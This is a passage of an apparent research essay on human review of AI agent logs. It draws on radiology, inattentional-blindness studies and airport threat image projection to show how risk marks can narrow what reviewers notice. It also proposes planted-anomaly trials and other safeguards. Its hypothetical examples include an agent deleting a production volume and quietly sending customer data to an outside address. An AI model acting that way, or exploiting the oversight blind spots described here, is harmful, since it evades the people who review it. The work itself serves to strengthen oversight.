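The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*. The table compares right suggestions with wrong ones, so it can't show how the radiologists would have done without suggestions. Some of the gap may come from right suggestions helping them. Also, 30% of the suggestions were wrong, a much higher share than in clinical use.

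The form of the advice may explain why experience helped more with aneurysms. An expert can inspect the spot marked on an artery and reject the mark if it is wrong. A suggested grade doesn't refer to a specific spot, and neighbouring grades can be hard to tell apart. Sánchez proposes a similar explanation for why AI has helped more in spotting lesions than in open-ended diagnosis, but nobody has tested it directly. If it is right, a mark that shows what the command deletes is safer than a bare label such as "medium risk", because the reviewer can check it.

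People can also see a case correctly and still act on wrong advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), residents graded breast images with access to an AI's risk estimate. When the estimate was wrong, their treatment decisions still followed it in 19.4% of the cases they graded correctly. In a log, a reviewer could recognise that action 287 deletes a production volume and approve the action anyway because the display gives it a low risk score.

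Evidence from a setting closer to agent review is more encouraging. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, had four radiologists check a first reading of 220 women's mammograms, done by either an AI system or one of five other radiologists. The odds that the checkers would overturn a wrong reading were about twice as high when it came from the AI. They also corrected more errors when they knew who had done the first reading (19.1%) than when they didn't (13.6%).

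But most of this extra scepticism went into rejecting false findings. Across AI and human first readers, the checkers rejected 193 of 394 false findings (49%) and caught the cancer in 20 of the 52 readings where the first reader had missed one (38%). The missed cancers may have been harder to see. But a false finding also gives the checker a specific spot to examine, unlike a missed cancer, so scepticism about marks may do little to help checkers find what the marks leave out.

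Taib's readers also handled false marks well. On healthy cases where the AI had raised a false alarm, they gave the correct answer 39% of the time with the AI and 21% without it. A normal mammogram reproduced in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* may show why. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it without the AI, but only two did with the AI, even though it displayed three marks. Those marks had suspicion scores of 10 to 35 out of 100, which may have been low enough to reassure the readers. The same reassurance would be dangerous if a program gave action 287 a low score.

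False marks slow reviewers down. Taib's readers took 25 seconds on cases with no marks and 34 seconds on cases with four or more. Still, these studies mostly support accepting more false marks in exchange for fewer missing ones, until the reviewer runs out of time.

### What happened in clinics

Wrong marks do enough damage that marks might be expected to fail in practice, and the record of the older CAD programs is disappointing. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003) suggests why. Nineteen radiologists read 120 mammograms, 31 of them from women whose cancer had surfaced after a screening that found nothing. With CAD, they identified the cancer in 42% of readings instead of 32%, but they also recalled healthy women in 24% of readings instead of 17%.

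This is a poor trade when cancer is rare. If the same changes applied to 1,000 women, 5 of whom had cancer, using CAD would mean about 0.5 more cancers found and about 70 more healthy women recalled, or roughly 140 for each additional cancer. The program marked nearly three places per case on average but missed the cancer in 15 of the 31 cases. Its marker recall of 52% is only slightly above the break-even point of 45%, though the 45% comes from a very different task.

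Newer systems have done much better. MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to mammography screening with AI support or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final analysis. Sánchez brings together the main results:

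| | With AI support | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that surfaced between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload also fell by 44%. The second row is the most relevant to early quitting, because cancers that surface between screenings include those that everyone overlooked. With AI, the rate of between-screening cancers stayed within the trial's safety margin and may have been slightly lower than without AI.

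MASAI tested sorting as well as marks. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* explains that the AI sent some examinations to one radiologist and others to two. This sorting may have helped by itself, because it concentrated the second reader's time on suspicious cases, and people miss less when targets are more common. The trial's results can't separate this effect from that of the marks. In early 2026, MASAI was the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

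The trial also doesn't rule out that radiologists did worse on unmarked cancers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI marked 85% of the cancers, and that radiologists found 90% of those and only 27% of the rest. They would then catch 0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.27, or about 81% of all cancers, almost exactly what the trial found. Patients as a whole would still be better off. The same result would be less reassuring in oversight, where the unmarked anomalies might all be of one new and harmful kind.

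In the MASAI trial, at least one radiologist read every woman's mammogram. Someone with five minutes to review an agent's log might never look at most of it, so MASAI is better evidence about adding marks to a complete reading than about using marks to replace one.

Colonoscopy offers a simpler comparison, since the program marks possible growths on the live video and the doctor otherwise works as usual. In a trial with 685 patients that Sánchez describes, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients with the marks and 40.4% without them. This is good evidence that marks can help experts in a live task. But the trial counted what doctors found, so it can't show whether they missed more of the growths the program failed to mark.

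Marks may also change how well people search without them. Sánchez reports on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a program. In colonoscopies done without the program, the adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% in the three months before its introduction to 22.4% in the three months after. Other changes over those months could explain the drop, and Sánchez found no other direct evidence of this kind. Still, this is better evidence than the essay-writing studies behind the claim that agent reviewers lose their skills. If the effect is real, the break-even calculation is too simple, because the 63% that reviewers would find without marks would fall as they got used to having them.

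## What reviewers miss because they did not expect it

A reviewer can read all 400 lines of the log, look directly at the dangerous one, and still not notice it because they are concentrating on something else. This is inattentional blindness, and getting the reviewer to look in the right place doesn't prevent it.

Suppose the display marks deletions, pushes to public repositories and leaked passwords. At action 203, the agent edits a settings file so that the company's nightly customer report goes to an unknown outside address. The edit fits none of the marked categories, but the line is clearly visible on the screen.

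### Missing what is in front of one's eyes

*Gorillas in our midst* (Simons and Chabris, 1999) describes an experiment that Neisser and Becklen published in 1975. They used a half-silvered mirror to overlay two films, one of a hand-slapping game and the other of three people passing a basketball. Viewers pressed a button at every slap or every pass, and could easily follow one game while ignoring the other. The researchers then added four odd events. When the hand-game players stopped and shook hands, one of the 24 viewers mentioned it unprompted and three more did when questioned. Half of the viewers showed no sign of noticing any of the four events.

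In Mack and Rock's much simpler task, people judged which arm of a briefly shown cross was longer, and on the fourth trial another object appeared along with the cross. About 25% missed the object when it was close to the cross and they were looking at the cross, but about 75% missed it when the cross was off to one side and the object was exactly where they were looking. Koivisto, Hyona and Revonsuo (2004), in *The effects of eye movements, spatial attention, and stimulus features*, recorded eye movements and also found that people often failed to notice objects they looked at directly.

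Simons and Chabris then ran the best-known version, with 192 viewers. In a 75-second film, a team in white and a team in black each passed a basketball, and viewers counted one team's passes. Partway through, a woman with an umbrella or a person in a gorilla suit walked through the game for five seconds, and 46% of the viewers missed it. In half of the films, the teams and the intruder were transparent overlays, which made them harder to see. But even when everyone was filmed together normally, a third of the viewers missed the intruder. Noticing had little to do with how badly viewers counted, so those who noticed were not simply neglecting their task.

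*Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes a 2013 study by Drew, Võ and Wolfe in which 24 experienced radiologists searched five CT scans for lung nodules. In the last scan, a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule faded in and out over five images. Twenty of the radiologists (83%) did not report it, although they spent an average of 5.8 seconds on those images. Eye tracking showed that 12 of the 20 had looked directly at the gorilla, so at most eight missed it because they did not look at it.

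### What governs noticing

People notice less when their main task is harder. In Simons and Chabris's study, 64% of viewers who kept a single count of passes noticed the intruder, compared with 45% of those who kept separate counts of bounced and thrown passes. But most of this difference came from the transparent films. In the ordinary films, the figures were 71% and 62%, a gap that could be due to chance.

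Other film experiments suggest that a viewer's task strongly affects what they notice. In one of Neisser's later studies, 6 of 28 viewers noticed a woman with an umbrella. After two practice rounds of the same task, 48% did, and people who watched without a task always noticed her. Wulff and Thomas (2021), in *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation*, describe a video of a busy shopping centre in which someone steals a shopping bag. Among viewers counting blue shirts, 81% missed the theft, compared with 62% of those counting shopping bags and 10% of those just watching.

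The difference between the two counting groups suggests a second influence, the *attentional set*, meaning the features or kinds of thing a person is looking for. People are more likely to notice something unexpected if it fits the set. The gorilla was black, and 58% of the viewers who followed the black team noticed it, compared with 27% of those who followed the white team. The umbrella woman wore pale colours that matched neither team, and viewers were about equally likely to notice her whichever team they followed. An attentional set may also explain some of the radiologists' misses, because they were looking for small bright spots and the gorilla was large and dark.

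An attentional set can also depend on meaning, which matters more in a log than colour does. Most (2013), in *Setting sights higher*, had people track four moving numbers and ignore four moving letters, or the reverse. The unexpected object was a capital E or its mirror image, a block-shaped 3. People were more likely to notice it when it belonged to the category they were tracking, even though the two shapes are nearly the same. *How Meaning Shapes Seeing* reports a similar advantage for unexpected items that shared a category with the attended items but no physical features. The advantage was larger for words than for pictures, which makes it more relevant to a log.

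### How marks could teach the wrong expectations

These results suggest that marks can do harm even when they are all correct. A reviewer who uses the display for months sees hundreds of marks, all on deletions, public pushes and passwords. They come to expect dangerous actions to fall into these categories, and they look for the same categories when they read the unmarked lines. Since people often overlook what doesn't fit their attentional set, the reviewer becomes less likely to notice the edit at action 203 than if they had never seen a mark.

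The least certain step is that marks change what the reviewer looks for. In the film experiments, the researchers told people what to attend to. The display includes no such instruction, so the reviewer would have to learn the categories from experience.

*Expectation-based blindness* (Zivony and Eimer, 2022) shows that people quickly form expectations that can make them miss things. Participants watched letters and digits appear one after another in the same place, ten per second, and reported the one inside a circle. For one group, the circled item was a letter on the first 19 trials and a digit on the 20th, and for another group the order was reversed. Accuracy fell from 93.7% on the 19th trial to 79.7% on the 20th, then returned to 93.8%. The circle always marked the right item, in the place where people were already looking, but some of them still failed to identify the item when its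 category was unexpected.

A second experiment tested whether novelty alone was enough to lower accuracy. People first saw the same three letters as targets for 19 trials. Accuracy dropped when the next target was a digit, but not when it was a letter that had never been a target. A third experiment, with human and animal faces, showed the same pattern. This effect would therefore probably not make reviewers much more likely to miss an unfamiliar deletion command, but it could make them miss an anomaly from another category.

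The effect was modest, at 10 to 20 percentage points, and it disappeared after one surprise trial. But the answer screen after that trial offered only digits, so even people who had missed the target learned that targets could now be digits. A reviewer who overlooks action 203 gets no such information.

People can also learn too narrow an idea of what is unusual. Wulff and Thomas describe an experiment in which everyone had missed the first unexpected object, a coloured shape that drifted across the screen while they counted other shapes. The same object then appeared twice more. When the last unexpected object had a different shape and colour and moved the other way, 13 of 100 people missed it, even though they had instructions to report anything unexpected at once. When it was the familiar object again, 4 of 100 missed it. Both rates are low, but people were about three times as likely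 to miss an object that differed from the one they had learned.

*When the WRENCH turns a few heads* (2024) gives little support for the hope that a strange event will make reviewers read more broadly. People were doing a task with pictures when the pictures suddenly changed to another category. They then became more likely to notice an unexpected word related to the new pictures than an unrelated one. The surprise alone did not draw their attention to unexpected words in general.

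This problem needs its own remedy because it affects a different part of the earlier formula for catching an anomaly, *g* × *q*. Early quitting lowers *g*, the chance that the reviewer looks at the line, while a narrow attentional set lowers *q*, the chance that a reviewer who looks will understand the problem and object. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer of a plain log has *g* = 0.95 and *q* = 0.50 for actions like 203, and that months of working with marked logs reduce these to 0.80 and 0.40. The chance of catching the anomaly falls from 0.475 to 0.32. Making the reviewer read every line would restore *g* but raise the chance only to 0.38, leaving more than half of the loss.

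Marks may offset some of this, because a new reviewer who does not know that an agent might push code to a public repository would learn it from them. Reviewers of plain logs also have attentional sets. An engineer who has spent years fixing bugs may look for bugs and pass over an unknown email address. The relevant comparison is therefore between what reviewers learn to look for from the marks and what they would have looked for without them.

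### A test with written reports

In the experiment closest to reading a log, Kates, Perche and colleagues (*Don't blink*, 2021) gave 90 physicians four written radiology reports, with three minutes to read each one and describe any abnormalities. One report contained a sentence that didn't belong. For 46 physicians it came from a normal eye examination, and for the other 44 it was a line from the television series *Doctor Who* telling the reader not to blink.

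Thirty-three of the 44 physicians (75%) noticed the television quotation, but only 10 of the 46 physicians (22%) pointed out the eye examination. A bad command in a log is more like the eye examination, because it uses the same vocabulary as the lines around it.

The 22% figure probably understates how observant the physicians were. They had to list abnormalities, and the stray sentence described a normal eye examination, so a physician who noticed it had little reason to mention it. The sentence was also in the body of the report, and some physicians may have read only the conclusions. Kates and colleagues did not track eye movements or measure how many physicians would notice the sentence under ordinary conditions.

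### Whether people register what they fail to report

If reviewers take in more than they report, better questions might recover some of the anomalies they seem to miss. Researchers tested this in five online experiments with more than 25,000 participants. In the first, a red line appeared beside a cross for a fifth of a second, and 107 of 374 people said they had noticed nothing unusual. When those 107 had to say which side the line had been on, 63.6% were right. If each person either knew the side or guessed, about 27% of the 107 knew it.

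When the task was to follow moving objects, which is closer to watching a live agent, people took in much less about what they said they had not noticed. In the last experiment, an orange or green shape crossed the screen for five seconds, and 29% of the people who saw this version said they had noticed nothing. Their sensitivity scores convert to about 52% correct on the shape's colour and 55% on its form, where guessing gives 50%. On the same assumption about guessing, only 5% of them knew the colour and 9% the form. They did no better than chance at saying which side the shape had been on.

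Forgetting doesn't seem to be the main reason for such misses. Simons and Chabris cite an experiment that stopped the film while the umbrella woman was halfway across the screen, so she was in the last image people saw. Only 7% reported her, compared with about a third of those who watched until she had walked off.

A reviewer who says that nothing looked odd could therefore still retain a trace of action 203, and a direct question such as "Did anything change who receives data?" might bring it out. But the operator has to know what to ask, which is unlikely when nobody expected that kind of failure. The traces are also faint, and although they included colours and simple shapes, it doesn't follow that people register what an unnoticed command would do.

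### Whether expertise or a warning helps

The evidence on expertise is mixed. This table gives the share of people who missed something unexpected. The last row comes from Kates and colleagues, and the other rows come from Wulff and Thomas.

| Task and unexpected item | Missed by the more experienced | Missed by the less experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated traffic stop, gun on the dashboard | 33% of police officers | 58% of trainees |
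| Watching security video, suspicious package | 61% of military staff | 50% of novices |
| Watching security video, woman dressed as a pirate | 76% of military staff | 81% of novices |
| Searching lung scans, gorilla | 83% of radiologists | 100% of non-radiologists |
| Reading radiology reports, stray sentence | 39% of faculty | 57% of residents |

The difference between faculty and residents could be due to chance, and the military staff did not differ reliably from the novices. The suspicious package is the most worrying case, because spotting such things is part of the job. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* cites a finding that skilled basketball players noticed the gorilla in the basketball film more often than novices, but concludes that expertise can also increase inattentional blindness. An operator can't assume that senior engineers will notice what a display leaves unmarked.

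Selecting reviewers who are naturally less likely to miss what they don't expect doesn't look promising either. Kreitz (2015), in *The influence of attention set, working memory capacity, and expectations*, describes the evidence on individual differences as "mixed and murky".

People are more likely to notice something if they have been told it might happen. Simons's *But did you see the gorilla?* describes a sequel to the gorilla film, made in 2010, when many viewers knew to expect a gorilla. They saw it, but in watching for it they overlooked other changes, such as a curtain behind the players changing colour. A training course that shows reviewers ten famous agent failures could likewise teach them to catch those ten without making them any better at noticing others.

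People told to look for danger in general also miss hazards. Wulff and Thomas describe an experiment in which people saw photographs of roads for 1.5 seconds and judged whether it was safe to drive there. 10% of them missed a child running towards the road, and more than half missed an adult or child standing close to it. They were looking for hazards, but had time for only six or seven fixations.

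### Where the comparison with logs is weak

In most of these experiments, the unexpected thing was irrelevant to the task, as a gorilla is to someone counting passes. A reviewer's whole job is to find anomalies, so the people who simply watched the shopping-centre video may be a fairer comparison, and 90% of them noticed the theft. More recent radiology research, which *Inattentional blindness in medicine* reviews, has also used unexpected findings that matter to patients, such as a large breast mass. Kates and colleagues cite one such study, in which experience did not protect radiologists.

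Logs also stay on the screen, and people read them in sequence. The gorilla walked away after five seconds, and Zivony and Eimer's letters and digits lasted a twentieth of a second before the next image covered them. A reader's eyes rest on a word for about four times that long, and the reader can go back if a sentence doesn't make sense. Reading moves attention along with the eyes, so a reviewer can hardly read a whole command while attending to something else. A wrong expectation could therefore have a much smaller effect in a log, unless the reviewer is skimming.

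The most important difference is that recognizing an anomaly in a log depends on understanding what the entry means. Anyone who notices a gorilla on a lung scan knows it doesn't belong there, but a reviewer can read action 203 attentively and see nothing wrong because they don't know which addresses belong to the company. Their approval alone doesn't show whether they lacked that knowledge or never read the line. Inattentional blindness would be a recognition miss, in which they read the line without registering that it changed who receives customer data. The same uncertainty applies to the dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers approved, because the experiment couldn't show which commands they had read.

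### An experiment that would settle the question

No one seems to have tested whether marking some categories of risk makes reviewers worse at noticing others. To test this directly, researchers could adapt Zivony and Eimer's design, using logs instead of letters. Each participant would review 20 short logs. The first 19 would contain anomalies from the same few categories, such as deletions and public pushes. Half of the participants would see most of these anomalies marked, and the other half would see the same logs without marks. After each log, everyone would learn which actions were anomalies, so both groups would have the same experience of what can go wrong.

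The 20th log would contain one unmarked anomaly. For half of each group it would belong to a familiar category, and for the other half to a new one, such as changing who receives data. The marked categories would stay the same throughout. The new category should vary between participants, so that one that is hard to spot doesn't distort the result.

Let *D* be the share of participants who catch the anomaly in the 20th log. The narrowing effect of the marks is

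N = [D(plain, new) − D(marks, new)] − [D(plain, familiar) − D(marks, familiar)].

Suppose participants with plain logs catch half of both familiar and new anomalies, while those used to marks catch 40% of the familiar ones and 20% of the new ones. The marks then lower detection by 10 percentage points for familiar anomalies and 30 for new ones, so *N* is 20 points. Early quitting would lower detection of both kinds, so the subtraction largely removes its effect.

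A participant may reason that a program that marks deletions would have marked this one if it were dangerous. This kind of trust would not cancel out, because it would lower detection of the familiar anomaly in particular and make *N* too small. Leaving some familiar anomalies unmarked in the earlier logs should limit the problem, because participants would learn that the program misses some.

The researchers also need to distinguish inattentional blindness from cases where participants never read the line, or read it and misjudged it. An eye tracker can show whether a participant's eyes rested on the line long enough to read it. Afterwards, the researchers can show the participant the line by itself and ask what it does and whether they would stop it. Mack and Rock used a similar final trial, in which people ignored the cross and looked only for the extra object. They attributed to inattentional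 blindness only the difference between what people noticed on that trial and on the surprise trial. A participant who reads action 203 by itself and still sees nothing wrong lacks the knowledge to judge it, so their miss is not evidence about their attention.

Each participant can be surprised only once, so the experiment needs many people. To have an 80% chance of detecting an *N* of 20 points at the usual 5% significance level, it would need about 180 people in each of the four groups, or roughly 700 in all. Detecting an effect of 14 points, the size of the drop in Zivony and Eimer's first experiment, would take about 1,500 people in all. Anthropic's permission experiment was similar in size, so this is feasible, though only a smaller group could use a laboratory eye tracker.

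If *N* were close to zero, an operator could address misses outside the marked categories mainly by getting people to read the unmarked lines and explaining what the commands do. A clearly positive *N* among participants who had read the line and could recognise the danger when shown it alone would mean that the marks had changed what people noticed.

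## Testing the display and keeping the unmarked parts covered

An operator deciding whether to use such a display needs to know whether its marks help their own reviewers with their own agent's logs, and can't wait for researchers to settle how marks affect attention in general. Published studies are a poor substitute for testing the display, because controlled studies of AI oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). The operator can instead carry out the last step of the design and insert harmless fakes, or *planted anomalies*, into real logs.

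### A trial of the marks

1. *Write the plants.* People who did not build the risk scorer should write them, since its builders are likely to think of the dangers it already covers. The program changes only what the reviewer sees, as in Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, so approving a plant does no harm.
2. *Measure detection without marks.* Reviewers read plain logs, and the operator counts how many plants they catch. Anyone who misses a plant then sees it alone, as in the proposed experiment on expectations, and the operator replaces any plant that most people still can't explain.
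3. *Assign reviewers at random.* Half get the marks and half keep the plain log. Assigning logs instead of people would be cheaper, but Moher's participants searched for less time even on displays without a circle once they trusted the circles. Reviewers who switched between displays could carry that habit into the plain logs and hide the harm.
4. *Give habits time to form.* A reviewer on the first day has no reason to trust the marks. A trial that ends within the week may therefore miss the early quitting that comes later.
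5. *Plant three sorts of anomaly.* Some have marks. Others are of a familiar kind but have no mark, such as a deletion that the scorer rated too low. The rest are of a kind that the system never marks, such as action 203, which sent customer data to an unknown address. Both groups see the same plants.

The operator should report the three detection rates separately, along with how often reviewers object to harmless actions. In this invented example, 70% of the plants have marks, 20% are unmarked but familiar, and 10% are of a new kind:

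| Planted anomaly | Caught with the plain log | Caught with the marked display |
|---|---|---|
| Marked | 63% | 89% |
| Unmarked, familiar kind | 63% | 42% |
| Unmarked, new kind | 50% | 30% |
| All plants together | 62% | 74% |

The average detection rate rises by 12 percentage points, but detection of both kinds of anomaly that the scorer doesn't mark falls by at least 20 points. The average also depends on the mix of planted anomalies, so a vendor could raise it by planting more of the kinds the scorer marks.

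### How many plants the trial needs

The fall from 63% to 42% is the one that Moher's participants showed when a trusted mark was in the wrong place. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between detection rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

planted cases, where p̄ is the average of the two rates. For 63% and 42%, this gives about 88. Half that difference would take nearly 350. The baseline matters too. If reviewers catch only 15% of the plants on a plain log, which is close to what Anthropic's testers managed, detecting the same one-third fall (to 10%) takes about 690 cases per group.

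The formula assumes the cases are independent, but ten cases from one reviewer are not, because a careless reviewer may miss most of them. If each reviewer sees *m* cases and ρ is the correlation between one reviewer's results, the operator has to multiply the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ. With ten cases per reviewer and a ρ of 0.1, each group needs 167 cases instead of 88, which takes 17 reviewers.

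Those 34 reviewers would each see 30 plants, ten of each sort. If every third log contained one, each person would review 90 logs, which would take seven and a half hours at five minutes a log. Spacing the plants further apart would be more realistic but take longer. A company the size of PocketOS doesn't have 34 reviewers, so the display's vendor would probably have to run the trial with several customers.

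### What airports learned from fake threats

Airports have done this for decades with *threat image projection*, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. The screener presses a button when they see a threat, and the system immediately shows whether it was a fake. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, analysed 1,199,838 of these insertions, seen by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The fakes appeared in 2.9% of bags.

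To check whether the scores reflected how well screeners detected real objects, the researchers compared them with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags. Screeners found 79% of the items. A screener who scored one standard deviation higher on the fakes had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the item in a covert test. But screeners caught a larger share of the fakes than of the real items, so a score on planted anomalies probably overstates how many real ones a reviewer would catch.

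One likely reason is that some fakes are unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had screeners rate a sample of the images, and they saw technical flaws in 24% and unrealistic scenarios in 26%. Fake log entries can be unrealistic too. If a plant at line 150 deletes a volume that the agent reads from at line 160, an attentive reviewer will recognise the fake. The operator also has to keep the plants out of the permanent record, where someone might later mistake them for real actions.

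The airport data also show how many fakes are needed to judge an individual. Buser and colleagues calculated *reliability*, the share of the variation between people's scores that comes from real differences between them. They cite a minimum of 0.7 for comparing groups and 0.8 when the score has consequences for the person.

| Reliability | Fakes needed per screener, first half-year | Fakes needed per screener, last half-year |
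|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 |

Average detection rose because the screeners changed. They may have improved or may have come to know the images, and the data can't separate the two explanations. As detection neared its ceiling, scores became too similar to tell the screeners apart. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest fakes when detection approaches 90%.

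A reviewer who sees one planted anomaly per working day would need about eight months to see 159. Planted anomalies are therefore much better for judging a display, since everyone's results can be pooled, than for judging one reviewer. Airports still use the scores to judge individuals. The EU prescribes extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes a similar US rule based on monthly performance.

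Fakes can't replace covert tests, according to Buser and colleagues. Screeners who only encounter fake threats may assume that a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no fake. A reviewer who questions action 203 and learns that it isn't a plant could make the same mistake, so the notice should tell them to investigate it as a real action. The equivalent of a covert test would be to give an agent a task that leads it to delete a decoy volume, which would test the risk scorer and the display as well as the reviewer.

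### An unaided first reading

The trial measures how much the marks reduce detection in the unmarked parts. Several safeguards could restore some of it. In the first, the reviewer reads the plain log and records which actions they would question before seeing the marks. The plain log also has to leave out the folding and shrinking, because a collapsed line reveals the program's low risk score as clearly as a missing mark does.

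Mitchell and colleagues call this pre-commitment and recommend it to counter *anchoring*, in which a suggestion pulls later judgments towards it. In *Thinking Twice* (2026), 130 people solved brain teasers. Those who had to try alone before using ChatGPT did better than those who could use it from the start and those who had no help. They also sent ChatGPT more prompts. This is encouraging, but brain teasers have answers that people can recognise, and ChatGPT can explain its reasoning, whereas a mark only shows people where to look.

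Radiologists call the same arrangement the *second-reader* workflow, in which the program's findings appear after the ordinary reading. *Software using artificial intelligence for nodule and cancer detection*, a review of research on lung screening, found eight studies of AI-assisted reading, but seven of them showed the findings during the reading. The review therefore provides little evidence on whether the order matters.

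Reading unaided first takes longer. The radiologists Kim and colleagues tested took 179 seconds per brain scan without AI and 136 seconds when they started from its marks. An unaided first reading loses that saving and adds the time to check the marks. A reviewer with five minutes for 400 actions could spend three on the plain log and two on the marks. By the earlier formula, the chance of looking at an average line during the first reading would then be 84%, instead of 95% with all five minutes, and each of 20 marks would get six seconds instead of 15. Someone watching a nine-second deletion live would have no time for an unaided reading.

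The first reading also provides an ongoing check on the risk scorer. Suppose reviewers correctly object to 30 real anomalies before they see any marks, and 18 of these are marked. Marker recall is then about 18/30, or 60%. The true figure is probably lower, because anomalies that are hard for the program to recognise may also be hard for people, and any that reviewers miss are not counted.

### Random checks of the unmarked parts

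Aviation rules can also require hand searches of a set share of bags. An operator can likewise have someone inspect a random sample of the unmarked actions, whatever their risk scores. If the sample is 5%, any single unmarked anomaly has a 5% chance of being in it. The chance that the sample includes at least one of 20 such anomalies is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64.

The inspector may miss an anomaly that is in the sample. If they recognise half of the anomalies they see, the chance of catching at least one of the 20 falls to 40%, and the chance of catching action 203 is 2.5%.

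Random checks therefore rarely stop a particular event, but they can show how often the scorer fails. With ten marks per log, 390 of the 400 actions are unmarked, and a 5% check covers about 20 of them. Over 100 logs, the inspector sees 1,950 unmarked actions. If three are anomalies, the best estimate is that all 39,000 unmarked actions contain about 60, though with so few finds the true number could plausibly be from 12 to 175. If the inspector finds none, there could still be up to about 60.

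Checking 20 actions at 15 seconds each adds five minutes per log, doubling the review time. For the same total time, the operator could have somebody inspect one log in 20 from beginning to end. This gives each anomaly the same 5% chance of being inspected and also lets the inspector notice harm that builds up over several steps, as with the relabelled volume. The estimate would be less precise if the anomalies cluster in a few logs, but seeing the context seems more important.

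### A second reviewer without marks

A second person can read the plain log without seeing the marks or the first reviewer's decisions. If the first reviewer misses 58% of the unmarked anomalies, the second misses 37%, and their misses are independent, both would miss the same 21% (0.58 × 0.37). Together they would catch 79%, compared with 42% for the first reviewer alone.

The weakest assumption is that the two reviewers' misses are independent. In the simplest experiment by Li and colleagues, with white letters on a plain grey background, misses were almost entirely random, so a second look would recover most of them. Misses were less random with faint letters, which are a better comparison for a line like action 287. Two engineers with the same training may also both fail to recognise an unknown address. The operator can use the plants to check for this. If 35% of the unmarked plants get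 past both reviewers, instead of the 21% expected from independent misses, the second reviewer is repeating many of the first one's misses.

Disagreements also take time to resolve. Sossavi and colleagues cite two evaluations in which AI replaced one of two independent mammogram readers. The number of cases that needed a further decision to resolve a disagreement rose by 38% in one and 11% in the other. An operator could avoid this step by stopping the agent whenever either reviewer objects, though this would cause more false alarms. Since a second reading doubles the labour, it makes most sense for agents that can reach production systems.

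### Required coverage and withheld marks

The display could also keep a log open until the reviewer has scrolled through every screen or opened every folded step. This is the easiest safeguard to build and probably the weakest. Guiding people over the whole display didn't reduce misses in Li's moving-square test or with the sectioned chest films. A reviewer with five minutes has three quarters of a second per action, so one who must open everything may just click through without reading. It makes more sense to require a recorded decision on the few commands that can't be undone.

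Withholding the marks from a random tenth of the logs is a better option because reviewers keep practising without marks and the operator can keep comparing the two displays. Mitchell and colleagues recommend such practice, proposing that people rotate between assisted and unassisted versions of a task. The direct loss in detection is small, at about 0.7 percentage points. With a marker recall of 59% and the detection rates from Moher's experiment, reviewers catch about 70% of the anomalies with marks and 63% without.

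The logs shown without marks have to be chosen at random. If marks disappeared only when the scorer was unsure, or only from low-risk logs, reviewers would learn what their absence meant. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI gives advice on six of eight tasks, and for the same reason, no single rule determines which two tasks get no advice. The display should also show a clear notice that the marks are off, because a reviewer who doesn't know this would take an unmarked log for a safe one.

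### Supports for the reviewer

Mitchell and colleagues place these measures in a longer list of supports, which also covers the reviewer's working conditions. They propose:

- questions at high-stakes moments, such as what assumption an approval rests on
- planted errors whose misses trigger a break, a change of task or retraining
- checks of the agent's summaries against its raw logs
- regular practice at the underlying work without AI
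- enforced breaks, and shifts that divide long tasks between several people
- reviewers who don't benefit from the output they approve, and who have no productivity targets that discourage scrutiny

Mitchell and colleagues argue that breaks, rotation, planted errors and audits have an advantage over relying on the reviewer's alertness, because these measures still work when the reviewer's judgment has declined. This is persuasive, but they drew the list from research in other fields and did not test it on people supervising agents.

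Limits on working time have the longest history. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* reports that the EU lets airport screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, although little is known about how their performance changes over time. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for security screening, cites a study of inserted threats in which detection fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. Reviewing two five-minute logs in a row would also take ten minutes, but nobody has measured this decline in log review.

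Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of doing the job. A reviewer who is sent for retraining after missing plants has a reason to object to everything. The system at the airport Buser studied could not detect this, because screeners also stop bags for ordinary violations such as too much liquid, and its totals did not separate those stops from false alarms. An operator should record false objections from the start. The results should also stay out of performance reviews, partly because a fair individual score requires many plants.

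None of this helps a reviewer who lacks the authority to act on what they find. Passi and Singh recommend that companies assign oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene, and that companies secure access to incident records and independent review.

### What the EU AI Act requires

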